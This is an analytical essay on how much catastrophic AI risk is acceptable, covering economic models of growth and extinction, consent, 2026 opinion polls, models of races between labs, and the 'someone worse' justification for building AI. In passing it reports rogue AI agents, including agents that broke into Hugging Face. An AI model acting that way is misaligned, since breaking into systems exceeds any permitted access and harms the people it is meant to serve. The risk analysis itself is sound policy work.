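The positive externalities of AI push firms towards too little risk. In the example, the firm keeps only $1 trillion of a $10 trillion gain. If a court could somehow make it pay the whole $1,000 trillion loss, the highest risk it would accept would be 1/1,001, or about 0.1%, and it would turn down projects that the public would want. A firm chooses as the public would if it bears the same share of the losses as it receives of the gains. This firm receives 10% of the gains and bears 0.1% of the losses, so on balance it takes too much risk.

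That balance could reverse for a modest improvement to a medical model with little potential for harm. In *Should AI companies become profit-maximizing firms?*, Nottingham recounts discussing two approaches with a law student. One is to make developers pay for the harm they cause, perhaps through insurance, and to subsidise innovation separately. The other is to spare them expensive liability because they already give away much of the value they create. An advantage of the first is that everyone can see the size of the subsidy, whereas under the second the public subsidises risk without knowing how much.

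### People with reason to want more speed

Members of the public would also accept different levels of risk. A patient might have a 20% chance of surviving the next five years, which an AI-designed treatment would raise to 60%. If survival is all that matters to this patient, a gamble on AI is worth taking as long as (1 − p) × 60% is more than 20%, where p is the chance that AI kills everyone. The patient would therefore rationally accept a risk of up to about 67%. A healthy person with a 99.5% chance of surviving the same period, whose risk of death AI would halve, should accept only about 0.25%.

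Both people are being reasonable, and no single level of risk suits them both. But the patient's case depends on the treatment arriving in time, and on frontier labs having to move fast for that to happen. Some medical advances may need only today's models and better laboratories.

### Jones's models of growth against extinction

The test in dollars treats every dollar as equally valuable, which is badly wrong when the gains are enormous. The Stanford economist Charles Jones built two models that correct this. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), he imagines a planner who cares about everyone's welfare and must choose how much to use an AI that speeds up growth but might end the world.

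In the simpler model, each year of AI use raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of extinction. The planner keeps using AI until the next year's risk outweighs the next year's growth. Jones finds that point by comparing the value of a year of life with a year's consumption. The average American consumes about $40,000 a year and values a year of life at about $250,000, so the ratio today is roughly 6. The planner should stop when the ratio reaches 10, which is the growth rate divided by the risk (10%/1%).

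How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a number, γ (gamma). If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's welfare. The value of life then rises so slowly that consumption must grow 55-fold to bring the ratio from 6 to 10. That takes 40 years, and the chance of extinction in that time is 1 − e^(−0.01 × 40), or 33%. If γ is 2, welfare has a ceiling, and the ratio reaches 10 after consumption has grown by just 57%. That takes four and a half years and carries a 4% risk. If γ is 3, the planner accepts a 2% risk.

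The answer also depends heavily on the size of the risk. If each year of use carries a 2% risk instead of 1%, growth divided by risk is 5, which is below today's ratio of 6, so the planner should never switch the AI on for any of the three values of γ. Jones calls both risk figures "completely made up", and experts' estimates of AI risk differ by far more than a factor of two.

In the richer model, humanity faces a one-time risk of extinction when it adopts the AI. If it survives, annual growth rises from 2% to 10%, or consumption immediately becomes unlimited. AI might also halve the death rate, which would raise life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The table gives the highest risk of extinction the planner should accept in each case.

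| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Unlimited consumption | Unlimited consumption and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

When γ is 2 or more, even infinite wealth barely raises the acceptable risk, because people already have nearly all the utility that wealth can provide. Longer lives raise the acceptable risk about sixfold when γ is 2 and about fourteenfold when γ is 3. Jones writes that longer lives are "in the same units" as extinction, since both change how many years people live.

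Giving more weight to the future makes the planner more cautious if AI brings only wealth, since there is more to lose, but less cautious if AI also lengthens lives. With γ at 3, unlimited consumption and very little discounting of the future, the acceptable risk falls to 0.9% without longer lives and rises to 91% with them. That result is a reason both to doubt how the model adds up welfare and to take longer lives seriously.

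Given these numbers, it is hard to claim that every decent planner would refuse a risk above 1%. Someone who believes that AI will soon double the human lifespan has a respectable argument for accepting a much higher risk. But the models compare AI now with no AI ever, and most people who want to slow the labs propose something in between. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to wait until the risk has fallen as far as it can.

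The option to wait can greatly lower the highest risk worth accepting. If a ten-year delay would remove the danger completely, the richer model, with γ at 2 and 10% growth, gives a limit for going ahead at once of about 5.8% instead of 29% when AI also lengthens lives. Without longer lives, the limit is about 1.6% instead of 4.9%. A delay that removed only some of the danger would lower the limits by less, and one that removed none would only postpone AI's benefits. The case for speed therefore depends largely on how much safer AI would become in the extra time.

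Currie (2026), in *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races*, summarises a later paper in which Jones calculates that a planner facing a risk of extinction from AI of about 1% should spend about 2% of national income on reducing it. That is similar to what countries spent on fighting COVID-19.

In Jones's models, a 10% chance that everyone dies is exactly as bad as the certain death of 10% of people. Many people think extinction is worse, and they should accept less risk than the models allow. The models also have one planner choosing for everyone, although Jones points out that poor people have more to gain from growth and would accept more risk than rich people. An average across everyone can justify a gamble that a large share of them would refuse.

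### Imposing a risk on everyone

Even if a gamble is good for people on average, whoever takes it for them must be entitled to do so. Häggström asks the reader to imagine sitting in a taxi with two close family members as a canal bridge begins to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would say no. Häggström then compares the driver to Sam Altman deciding in August 2025 whether to release GPT-5, which OpenAI released that month.

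Häggström names three differences between the driver's case and Altman's. The passengers know the odds, while nobody has a reliable estimate of the risk from a new AI model. Far more is at stake with AI, both in the great benefits to millions of customers and in the risk to eight billion lives. The driver asks the passengers first, whereas Altman asked hardly any of the people whose lives might be at risk. Häggström thinks all three differences give Altman a stronger duty of restraint than the driver has.

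The point about permission seems right, but the points about unknown odds and higher stakes are less clear. Not knowing the odds is a reason for caution when the worst case is extinction, but it also means the risk from GPT-5 may have been far below 1%. The point about the stakes is the weakest, because the basic test depends on the size of the loss relative to the gain. Five minutes is about one four-millionth of the 40 years that a passenger might have left, so the taxi jump would be a bad bet even at odds of one in a million. The benefits of advanced AI are much larger in proportion, which is why Jones's planner can accept a risk of several per cent. The taxi example illustrates well why people resent being gambled with, but its odds are a poor guide to where the limit for AI should be.

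Häggström does not set a limit either. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has suggested that everyone has a "Faust parameter", the highest chance of extinction they would accept in return for advanced AI, and has put his own at 2%. His reason is that AI might save humanity from some of the many other threats it faces. Häggström warns against applying such a number to each new model. If every release carried a 2% risk, the chance of surviving 35 of them would be 0.98^35, or just under a half. A limit on risk therefore has to cover the whole programme, including every company's releases.

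Forbidding all risks to people who have not agreed to them would be absurd. Every driver slightly endangers strangers, and Häggström notes that even crossing a street has a tiny chance of setting off events that end in global catastrophe. The usual defence of such risks is that everyone imposes them on everyone else and is better off for it, so each person would have reason to agree to them in advance. This defence fits AI badly because a handful of companies impose the risk, the benefits may be very uneven, and nobody can opt out.

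Medicine has a stricter standard, informed consent, under which a doctor needs the patient's agreement to a treatment. This standard doesn't work for projects that affect everyone, because it requires giving each person a veto. One refusal would stop a project, and hardly any large technology would ever have gone ahead. Häggström therefore asks for democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it well. He writes that nothing like this exists.

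Democratic consent would be better than none, but it has limits. The three leading labs are American, and the other 95% or so of humanity has no vote in American elections. A majority can also vote to put a minority in danger. And elected governments have taken such gambles in secret. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, physicists on the Manhattan Project considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They thought it very unlikely, and the government went ahead without asking the public.

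### What the 2026 polls asked

Opinion polls are the closest thing so far to a public answer on how much AI risk is acceptable. The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC polled 2,140 American adults between 24 and 28 September 2026, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% said AI technology in the US was developing too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. Another 27% chose "about right" and 8% chose "too slow", according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026).

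The question mentions neither danger nor benefit, so people worried about jobs, electricity bills or extinction could all give the same answer. On a separate, more specific question, about 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important for the government to make sure that AI stays under human control. But about as many said the same about protecting workers, and only about half said so about promoting innovation.

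The wording does not seem to have produced the majority. In February, Pew Research Center asked a similar question but let people say they were not sure, and 16% did. Another 63% said AI was advancing "too quickly", 19% said the pace was about right, and 2% said it was too slow (*Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026). The undecided seem to come mostly from people who would otherwise say the pace is fine.

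In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 38% of Americans were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". That wording sets a low bar, since someone who thinks the chance is one in a thousand could sensibly be somewhat concerned. When people had to choose, 52% worried more about humans using AI to do harm and 33% about AI agents acting on their own.

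Other Quinnipiac questions asked people to weigh safety against progress in AI. In the poll, 86% favoured making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% were against. Given four options for what American AI companies should do, 30% chose to "stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated", and 47% chose to slow down. International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026) adds that 81% put safety ahead of staying at the forefront of AI innovation, and 14% did the reverse. Gallup got a similar result when it asked whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly. 80% said yes, and 9% preferred faster development.

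These large majorities, found in several polls with different wording, are good evidence that most Americans would give up some speed for some safety. The polls are also evidence about consent, since 74% told Quinnipiac that they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on AI, technology companies came fourth among the bodies people wanted to make decisions about advanced AI, behind international scientific organisations, government regulators and independent scientists. Elections offer these voters little help, because 39% in the AP-NORC poll trusted neither party to handle AI well, a larger share than trusted either party.

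None of these polls measured how much risk people would accept. They gave no probability, and "slows down" could mean a month or twenty years. A respondent might support safety standards that delay a chatbot and oppose standards that delay a cancer drug. The polls also covered only Americans, and the autumn ones followed weeks of news about rogue agents and warnings from inside the labs. That news probably affected the answers somewhat, although the share who told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives was 53%, hardly changed since March.

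A poll could better estimate the risk a public would accept by describing a definite benefit, such as a cure for most cancers ten years sooner, and asking different groups whether they would accept it at a 0.1%, 1% or 10% chance that AI kills everyone. The answers would still be rough. Up to about a fifth of people already choose "not sure" on some AI questions, according to an interview by 80,000 Hours, and most people have no practice in telling a 1% risk from a 0.1% risk.

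## How competition between labs changes the risk each accepts

If a lab turns down a gamble and a rival takes it, the lab can lose its market and still suffer the disaster it hoped to avoid. Since 2013, researchers have built models of the race between AI developers. In most of them, rivalry makes a lab accept more danger than it would alone. The models differ on what happens when more labs join, when labs have more money and chips, or when labs know more about each other.

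### The original race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability between 0 and μ, then chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

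A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* stands for enmity. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with *e* = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

A team without rivals would choose complete safety, because it wins whatever it does. Now suppose that one of *n* equally careful teams cuts its safety by a small amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and taking the win from a rival is worth *s* × *e*, so it gains ε*se*/μ. Its AI also becomes more dangerous by ε. That matters only if the team wins, which has a probability of 1/*n*, so the cut costs it ε/*n*. The teams keep cutting until the gain no longer exceeds the cost, at

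*s* = μ/(*en*),

or they choose complete safety if the formula gives more than 1.

If μ and the enmity *e* are both 1, two teams settle at a safety level of 0.5 and five teams at 0.2, so the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 80%. With more rivals, each team is less likely to win, and only the winner benefits from its own precautions. Halving the enmity makes two teams completely safe and lowers the risk with five teams to 60%.

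In this model, a disaster would hit every team, and all of them know the odds. They still cut safety, which helps explain how lab leaders could knowingly risk a disaster that would kill them too.

These figures assume that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know more. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when μ is 2 and enmity is 1:

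| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks. When every team's capabilities are public, the leader takes only as much care as its lead allows, so the danger is greatest when the top two teams are close in capability.

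More teams can also make the race safer. If each team knows only its own capability, enmity is 0.5, and skill matters a great deal (μ = 6), the risk falls from 2.1% with two teams to 0.5% with five. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

The race model assumes that precautions always slow a team down, which is often untrue of commercial AI. Customers want an AI system that follows instructions and doesn't delete their files, so a lot of safety work also improves the product. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that fierce competition should therefore increase spending on preventing many types of accident, but that labs neglect research on rare catastrophes. The race model fits those catastrophes best, because customers can't tell which lab has guarded against them.

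### More firms, or richer ones

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, models firms that divide limited resources, such as computing power and researchers, between speed and safety. Putting more into speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while putting more into safety lowers the chance that AGI brings "doom" but delays AGI's arrival. The model assumes that firms see enormous value in being first and that doom harms every firm, whichever one causes it.

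In the model, dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms makes the race faster and more dangerous. Each firm puts a larger share of its resources into speed because it fears a rival will win, so the industry as a whole spends more on speed and less on safety.

As the number of firms grows, the danger can become so great that achieving AGI has a negative expected value even for the firm that gets there. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues call the number of firms at which this happens the critical market size. Firms still race above that size because, as Dziuda told the authors' university, a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win (UChicago Harris, 2026).

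An invented example shows how this can be rational. Suppose safe AGI is worth 100 to the firm that builds it, doom is a loss of 150 to every firm, and the chance of doom is 50%. Reaching AGI is then worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 150 = −25, so the firm would prefer that nobody built it. But if rivals will build it anyway, staying out is worth −75, while joining with a one-in-five chance of winning is worth 0.2 × 0.5 × 100 − 75 = −65. The firm should join unless its entry would push the chance of doom above about 56%. The result depends on the firm being fairly sure that others will go ahead and that its own effect on the danger is small. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) goes further, with a model in which the size of the loss from disaster does not affect the decision at all.

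Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on safety also depends on the critical market size. More resources make AGI safer below that size, because firms can invest in safety as well as speed, and more dangerous above it. A government that limits computing power would therefore delay AGI in either case, but could make it less safe if the industry has few firms. Nobody has shown whether today's industry is above or below the critical size, which makes the finding hard to use.

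Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. In the model, a cautious government-backed AGI project could help, because private firms may respond by being more careful. The model also implies that firms have an honest commercial reason to ask for regulation, since a rule that binds everyone relieves each of them of the pressure to keep up.

The result about the number of firms depends on a fixed pool of resources. A new lab often brings its own investors and chips, so its arrival need not leave the others with less. The model also accounts for firms' incentives but not their competence, so merging labs might not help if the merged lab had worse managers or faced weaker outside criticism.

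### How much of the hurry comes from rivalry

A lab might go too fast because it ignores harm to others or because it wants to beat its rivals. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) separates these causes by asking how much a month of delay must reduce the danger before a lab will agree to wait.

Gan imagines three labs that would all lose their business in a catastrophe. If one rule set the same pace for all of them to maximise their joint profit, it would delay them by a month for a cut in the danger of only 0.25 percentage points, enough to cover the cost of receiving profits later. (Gan measures the danger as an accumulated hazard, which is close to a probability when it is small.) A lab choosing alone counts only its own third of the loss, so it requires a cut three times as large, 0.75 points, to accept the same delay. Competition for market leadership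 adds another 7.5 points, raising the required cut to about 8.3.

In Gan's main scenario, the racing labs take 18 months to go from AI that can automate programming to AI that surpasses top human scientists, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule, the same progress takes 69 months and the chance of catastrophe is 6%. The rule leaves out harm to the public, so the labs would choose this slower pace for their own profit if they could all be held to it.

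Rivalry accounts for about 65% of the difference in risk between the two cases. That figure is an average, because rivalry's share depends on whether Gan removes rivalry before or after he removes the labs' disregard for each other's losses. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, rivalry accounts for 44% of the difference.

These numbers don't measure how hard real labs are racing. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of competition so that the labs in the model spent half of their computing power on research. The model is more useful for comparing policies. If only one lab slows to the pace of the common rule, its two rivals cut research from 50% to just 35% of their computing power, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. This reduction is about a quarter of what the rule would achieve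 if it bound all three labs. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a firm's convincing commitment to caution slows its rivals, but Gan's result suggests that the response may be modest.

The same model gives reason to doubt policies that improve safety without limiting speed. When Gan raises the share of computing power that every lab uses for safety from 5% to 25%, the labs respond by racing harder, and the risk falls only to about 54%. Gan applies this point to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but doesn't limit how fast they develop AI.

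Gan also finds that more labs make the race more dangerous, with a 53% chance of catastrophe for two labs, 75% for three and 81% for four. Each lab keeps its own computing power, so the result doesn't depend on labs sharing a fixed pool. It does assume that the total danger at a given pace is the same however many labs there are. If each new lab adds its own danger instead, each may race less hard as the number grows, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated.

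### The unilateralist's curse

Labs could take too much risk even if they didn't compete. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) describes a group whose members all want what is best for everyone but judge separately whether to take some step. If any one of them can take the step alone, the most optimistic member decides for the group.

Suppose a step, such as letting AI agents run a lab's research without supervision, is unsafe, and each of five labs has a 20% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that all five judge it correctly is 0.8^5, or 33%, so there is a 67% chance that at least one goes ahead. To bring the chance that any lab goes ahead down to 20%, each lab would have to cut its chance of error to about 4.4%.

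The calculation assumes that the labs make their mistakes independently, but they hire from the same small group of researchers, read the same papers and use similar tests. If they always reached the same judgement, the chance that at least one went ahead would fall from 67% to 20%. If they reached a shared judgement half the time and independent ones the other half, it would be 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 67%, or about 44%. But shared judgements also make it more likely that all five labs are wrong together, leaving none to warn of the danger. This happens only about once in 3,000 cases when judgements are independent, but about once in ten in the half-shared example.

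Bostrom and colleagues suggest each party should ask what it would believe if it turned out to be the most optimistic of the group, and raise its standard for acting. In one of their examples, a typical error in estimating a step's value is 1. Two parties should then each act only if their estimate is above 0.54, and four parties only if it is above 1. Parties can also share their evidence, or leave the decision to an institution they all accept.

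The unilateralist's curse can also block good steps. If a joint slowdown needs every lab to agree, and each of five labs has an independent 20% chance of wrongly rejecting it, the slowdown fails 67% of the time. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online essay, objects to the idea that acting without others' consent is especially likely to do harm. It notes that Bostrom and his co-authors concede that history doesn't clearly support their principle. The arithmetic holds regardless, but it doesn't show how often the cautious majority is right. The curse matters most for steps that nobody can undo, because a lab that wrongly holds back can usually change its mind later.

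### When it helps to know what rivals can do

Sharing evidence reduces the curse, but in Armstrong and colleagues' model, knowing more about rivals can increase the danger. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager found in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (2023) that whether it does depends on how decisive a small lead is. Their model has two states instead of several teams, but the choice between safety and speed is the same.

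When rivals know each other's capabilities, they relax if they are far apart, because the leader is secure and the other has little hope of catching up, but they cut safety to get ahead if they are close. The second effect can outweigh the first if the slightest lead guarantees victory, as Armstrong and colleagues assumed. If luck matters enough, cutting safety does less to improve a rival's chance of winning, and public knowledge is safer than each side knowing only its own capability. In the comparison Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, public knowledge is safer when a lead equal to a tenth of the speed gained by dropping all precautions gives less than about a 65% chance of winning.

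Their historical evidence is weaker than their mathematics. They argue that the US rushed to build long-range missiles in the late 1950s because it wrongly believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. By 1961 the US knew it had 40 missiles to the Soviets' four, yet it had more than 1,000 by 1965, so most of the build-up came after it had corrected the mistake. Sputnik fits better because the Soviet satellite revealed a close race in October 1957, and the US hurried to launch its own within four months.

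For AI labs, public knowledge probably helps as long as customers can easily switch to a better model a few months later, but it could become dangerous if recursive self-improvement turned a small lead into a permanent one. Emery-Xu and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. They find that the race becomes more dangerous as the loser's precautions matter more, because each side's care then partly protects the other. Dropping the assumption seems to fit AI better, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face came from models OpenAI never planned to release.

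Knowing whether a rival has stopped may matter more than knowing how capable it is. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis was asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and he answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei agreed that this would be better but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to reach. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, quote this exchange and study two firms facing this problem. Each firm would stop once the danger was high enough if the other did too, and the danger ends only when both have stopped.

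If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, the race always ends at some limit. A firm that reaches the limit can stop, knowing that its rival will notice and prefer to stop too. But if each firm is slow to learn that the other has stopped, both may race until disaster, since the first to stop falls behind while the danger continues. The same happens, no matter how good the monitoring is, if each firm is sufficiently convinced that the other will never stop.

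Faster detection of whether a rival has stopped usually helps, but it can also tempt each firm to wait for proof that the other has stopped. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a firm that stops can't restart. Real labs can restart, so a pause would reassure a rival less than it does in their model, and the rival would need to keep checking.

### Signs that rivalry is driving a decision

Release deadlines are the best place to look for the effect of competition. OpenAI's executives reportedly responded to the warning about monitoring in a way that shows pressure from a release date, but the desire for revenue could create that pressure even without competitors. The evidence for rivalry would be stronger if OpenAI had moved the date earlier after a competitor announced a model, or if staff had named the competitor in internal messages as the reason.

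The precautions a lab cuts also help show whether competition is the cause. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* cites reports of leading companies rushing their tests for dangerous capabilities. Competition is a likely cause if a lab shortens those tests but keeps the ones that customers would notice, while a lab that neglects both may simply be badly run.

A lab's behaviour over time is better evidence of how competition affects it than any single decision. If competition makes a lab accept more risk, we would expect it to take more care when its lead grows and less when a competitor closes in. An official can ask the lab how long it spent on safety testing before each release and compare the answers with competitors' release dates. A few releases won't prove much, because models and tests also change.

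Statements like those of Hassabis and Amodei mean little unless the lab acts on them. A lab that goes fast only because others do should support a limit that binds all labs and let outsiders check its training runs, so that rivals can see when it slows down.

When one lab takes a step that others have examined and rejected, it may be responding to competition, or it may be the most optimistic of the group. An official can ask whether the lab saw the others' evidence and whether it would still go ahead if its nearest competitor were a year behind. If it would, easing the competition won't change the decision, and the official should have someone outside the lab review its safety judgement.

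## Testing the claim that someone worse would build it

Founders of frontier labs have often said both that advanced AI could be catastrophic and that they should build it. They reconcile the two with the "someone worse" argument, which holds that a careful lab lowers the total risk by building dangerous AI, because a less careful party would otherwise build it. If that is right, a lab can take a large gamble and still leave the public safer. The argument could be true in a particular case, so officials shouldn't dismiss it as an excuse. But every lab can make it about the others, and they can't all be more careful than their rivals.

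### OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as answers to a rival

In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk that stopping humanity from developing AI was almost certainly impossible. If AI was coming anyway, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* reproduces the email, which became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. A month later Altman sent Musk a plan for the new lab, reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk*. The lab's mission was to create the first general AI and use it to empower individuals, with safety as "a first-class requirement".

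Google had bought DeepMind in 2014, and Musk's distrust centred on DeepMind's co-founder, Demis Hassabis. Musk feared that Hassabis "could create an AGI dictatorship", according to Tom's Hardware. In January 2016, weeks after OpenAI's launch, Hassabis wrote to Musk that OpenAI's approach was "actually very dangerous" and might increase the risk to the world, according to emails published by Internal Tech Emails. They were arguing about OpenAI's plan to share its work openly, which could give anyone access to a powerful system. Hassabis had an obvious interest in discouraging a competitor, but his objection was serious, and OpenAI later kept its most capable models closed.

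Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic the next year. They expected models to keep improving as developers used more computing power, and they wanted a company that gave safety more weight than they thought OpenAI did. Amodei had already seen Microsoft gain a veto over the OpenAI promise of restraint he cared about most.

Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018. In March 2023 he signed an open letter asking AI labs to pause for six months. No leading lab paused, and that July he launched xAI. Hagy (2023) wrote in Fortune that Musk and Altman agreed AI could wipe out humanity, and that this was why they were racing each other to build a superintelligence that served human interests.

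OpenAI's founders saw Google as the danger, and within a few years Anthropic's founders and Musk were setting up labs because they distrusted OpenAI. Each may have been right about their rival. But OpenAI's founders had worried about one leading lab, and now there are three. Two of those three began as attempts to make AI safer.

### The race to the top

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) gives the most developed version of the argument. Amodei writes that the risk of disaster depends on how carefully developers train their models, how well they can see what a model is doing, and whether they will hold it back if something looks wrong, so building AI is unlike rolling dice with fixed odds. A careful company can therefore lower the risk from other companies' models as well as its own by publishing safety methods that others adopt, attracting talented people who want to work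 responsibly, and giving the public better information. Amodei calls this the "Race to the Top" and says it could make the overall risk lower than if Anthropic did not exist.

Amodei's main example is recruitment. When a candidate chooses Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few candidates have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

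Amodei says this does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* nevertheless lists him, with Musk and Altman, among lab leaders who justify acceleration by their belief that they are safer than others. His essay partly supports both readings. He says the race to the top can work for a company that is behind, but works better for the leader, which can pull the others up with more force. He then concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field", and that Anthropic has handled this tension imperfectly.

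The best public evidence of imitation is the spread of safety policies that tie stronger safeguards to more capable models. Anthropic published one in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. But the British government had asked the leading labs to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, so Anthropic's example may explain only part of this. The evidence would be stronger if competitors copied a practice that delayed them by months or cost them large amounts of money. Amodei believes Anthropic's record has vindicated the strategy, but he has an interest in that conclusion, and nobody can observe how the other labs would have behaved without Anthropic.

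### Four premises and a worked example

The "someone worse" argument needs four things to be true, and an official can test each of them separately:

- **A rival would get there about as soon.** The test is how far behind the next-best builder is, and whether it would keep up its pace if the leader slowed down.
- **The rival would be more dangerous.** An official can compare the two developers' safety records, which are better evidence than what their founders say about each other.
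- **Joining does not speed up the race or worsen others' conduct.** The evidence is what competitors did after the new lab arrived.
- **No joint restraint is available.** A lab that says this should be able to show what terms it offered its rivals and how they replied.

Suppose that without a new lab, the chance of catastrophe is 20%. A careful entrant would have a one-in-three chance of building powerful AI first, and its AI would carry a risk of 15%. If the rivals' AI carries a risk of *r*, the total risk is

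⅓ × 15% + ⅔ × *r*.

If the rivals' risk, *r*, stays at 20%, the total risk is 18.3%, which is 1.7 percentage points lower than without the entrant. Entry helps only if *r* stays below 22.5%, because at that level the total is back to 20%. A few skipped tests at each rival could cancel the benefit.

In this example, the rivals' conduct matters twice as much as the entrant's, because they are twice as likely to build it first. If they copy the entrant's methods and *r* falls to 18%, the total falls to 17%. This is an equally good reason to take the race to the top seriously and to worry about how competition affects everyone else.

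The result also depends on how likely the entrant is to win. If it has a one-in-ten chance, a rise of about 0.6 percentage points in the rivals' risk would cancel the benefit. If it has an even chance, the rise would have to be 5 points. So the argument is strongest for a lab that expects to lead, but such a lab is also the most likely to make others hurry.

Founders have to guess all these numbers, and they are likely to guess too low for their own lab's risk, set here at 15%. If the true figure is 19%, entry stops helping once the rivals' risk passes 20.5%. The formula also leaves out any harm from labs that don't finish first.

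### How close the next-best builder is

The nearest rival to any American lab is another American lab. If OpenAI, Anthropic or Google stopped tomorrow, the other two would probably carry on, so the premise about timing is easy to satisfy. But those rivals are under the same laws and hire from the same group of researchers, so it is much harder to show that they are clearly worse.

When lab leaders want to cite a more threatening rival, they usually name China. Amodei writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". The best Chinese models are closer to the leading models than that rivalry might suggest. Many are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far each open-weight model lags by finding the first day on which a publicly available closed model matched its score. By this measure,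 on 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177.

Other estimates are a little longer. In September, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the gap between open and closed models at about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks they can handle. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, Dan Wang gave American labs a lead of six to nine months over Chinese ones. Ahmed's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) reports that the Chinese lag could grow to as much as nine months. These figures don't measure quite the same thing. Raschka compares only public models and notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private ones.

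Whether three months counts as "about as soon" depends on what people could do with the time. If safety research lowers the risk by one percentage point every six months, three months would lower it by half a point, which matters far less than a rival's AI being 5 points more dangerous. If AI is doing most of the research by then, three months might lower the risk much more.

The gap in computing power is far wider than the gap between models. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, studied one of China's largest AI data centres for the research group Epoch AI. They counted cooling equipment in satellite images to estimate how much power the buildings could use, then combined this with estimates of Huawei's chip sales. They estimated that the site has the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90% chance that the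 true number is between 36,000 and 141,000. That is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, and they expect the site to stay far behind until at least 2028. Of the other Chinese sites they examined closely, only two were likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

National estimates also show an American lead in computing power, which matters because a comparison of two sites could mislead if China had many more of them. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the lead at about nine to one, and Freedom Frequency puts it at roughly seven to one. The gap in chip production is wider. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei will produce about one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia. Chinese companies also use foreign chips, so this figure overstates how far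 behind the country is.

Chinese labs are very short of computing power yet only months behind, partly because they build on American work. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) lists smuggled chips, espionage and distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one, among the sources of Chinese capability. The essay also discusses how the gap would change if American labs slowed down. If the US were three months ahead and halved its speed, Chinese labs would catch up in six months at their present pace. But they would never catch up if they could manage only half that pace without new American models to copy.

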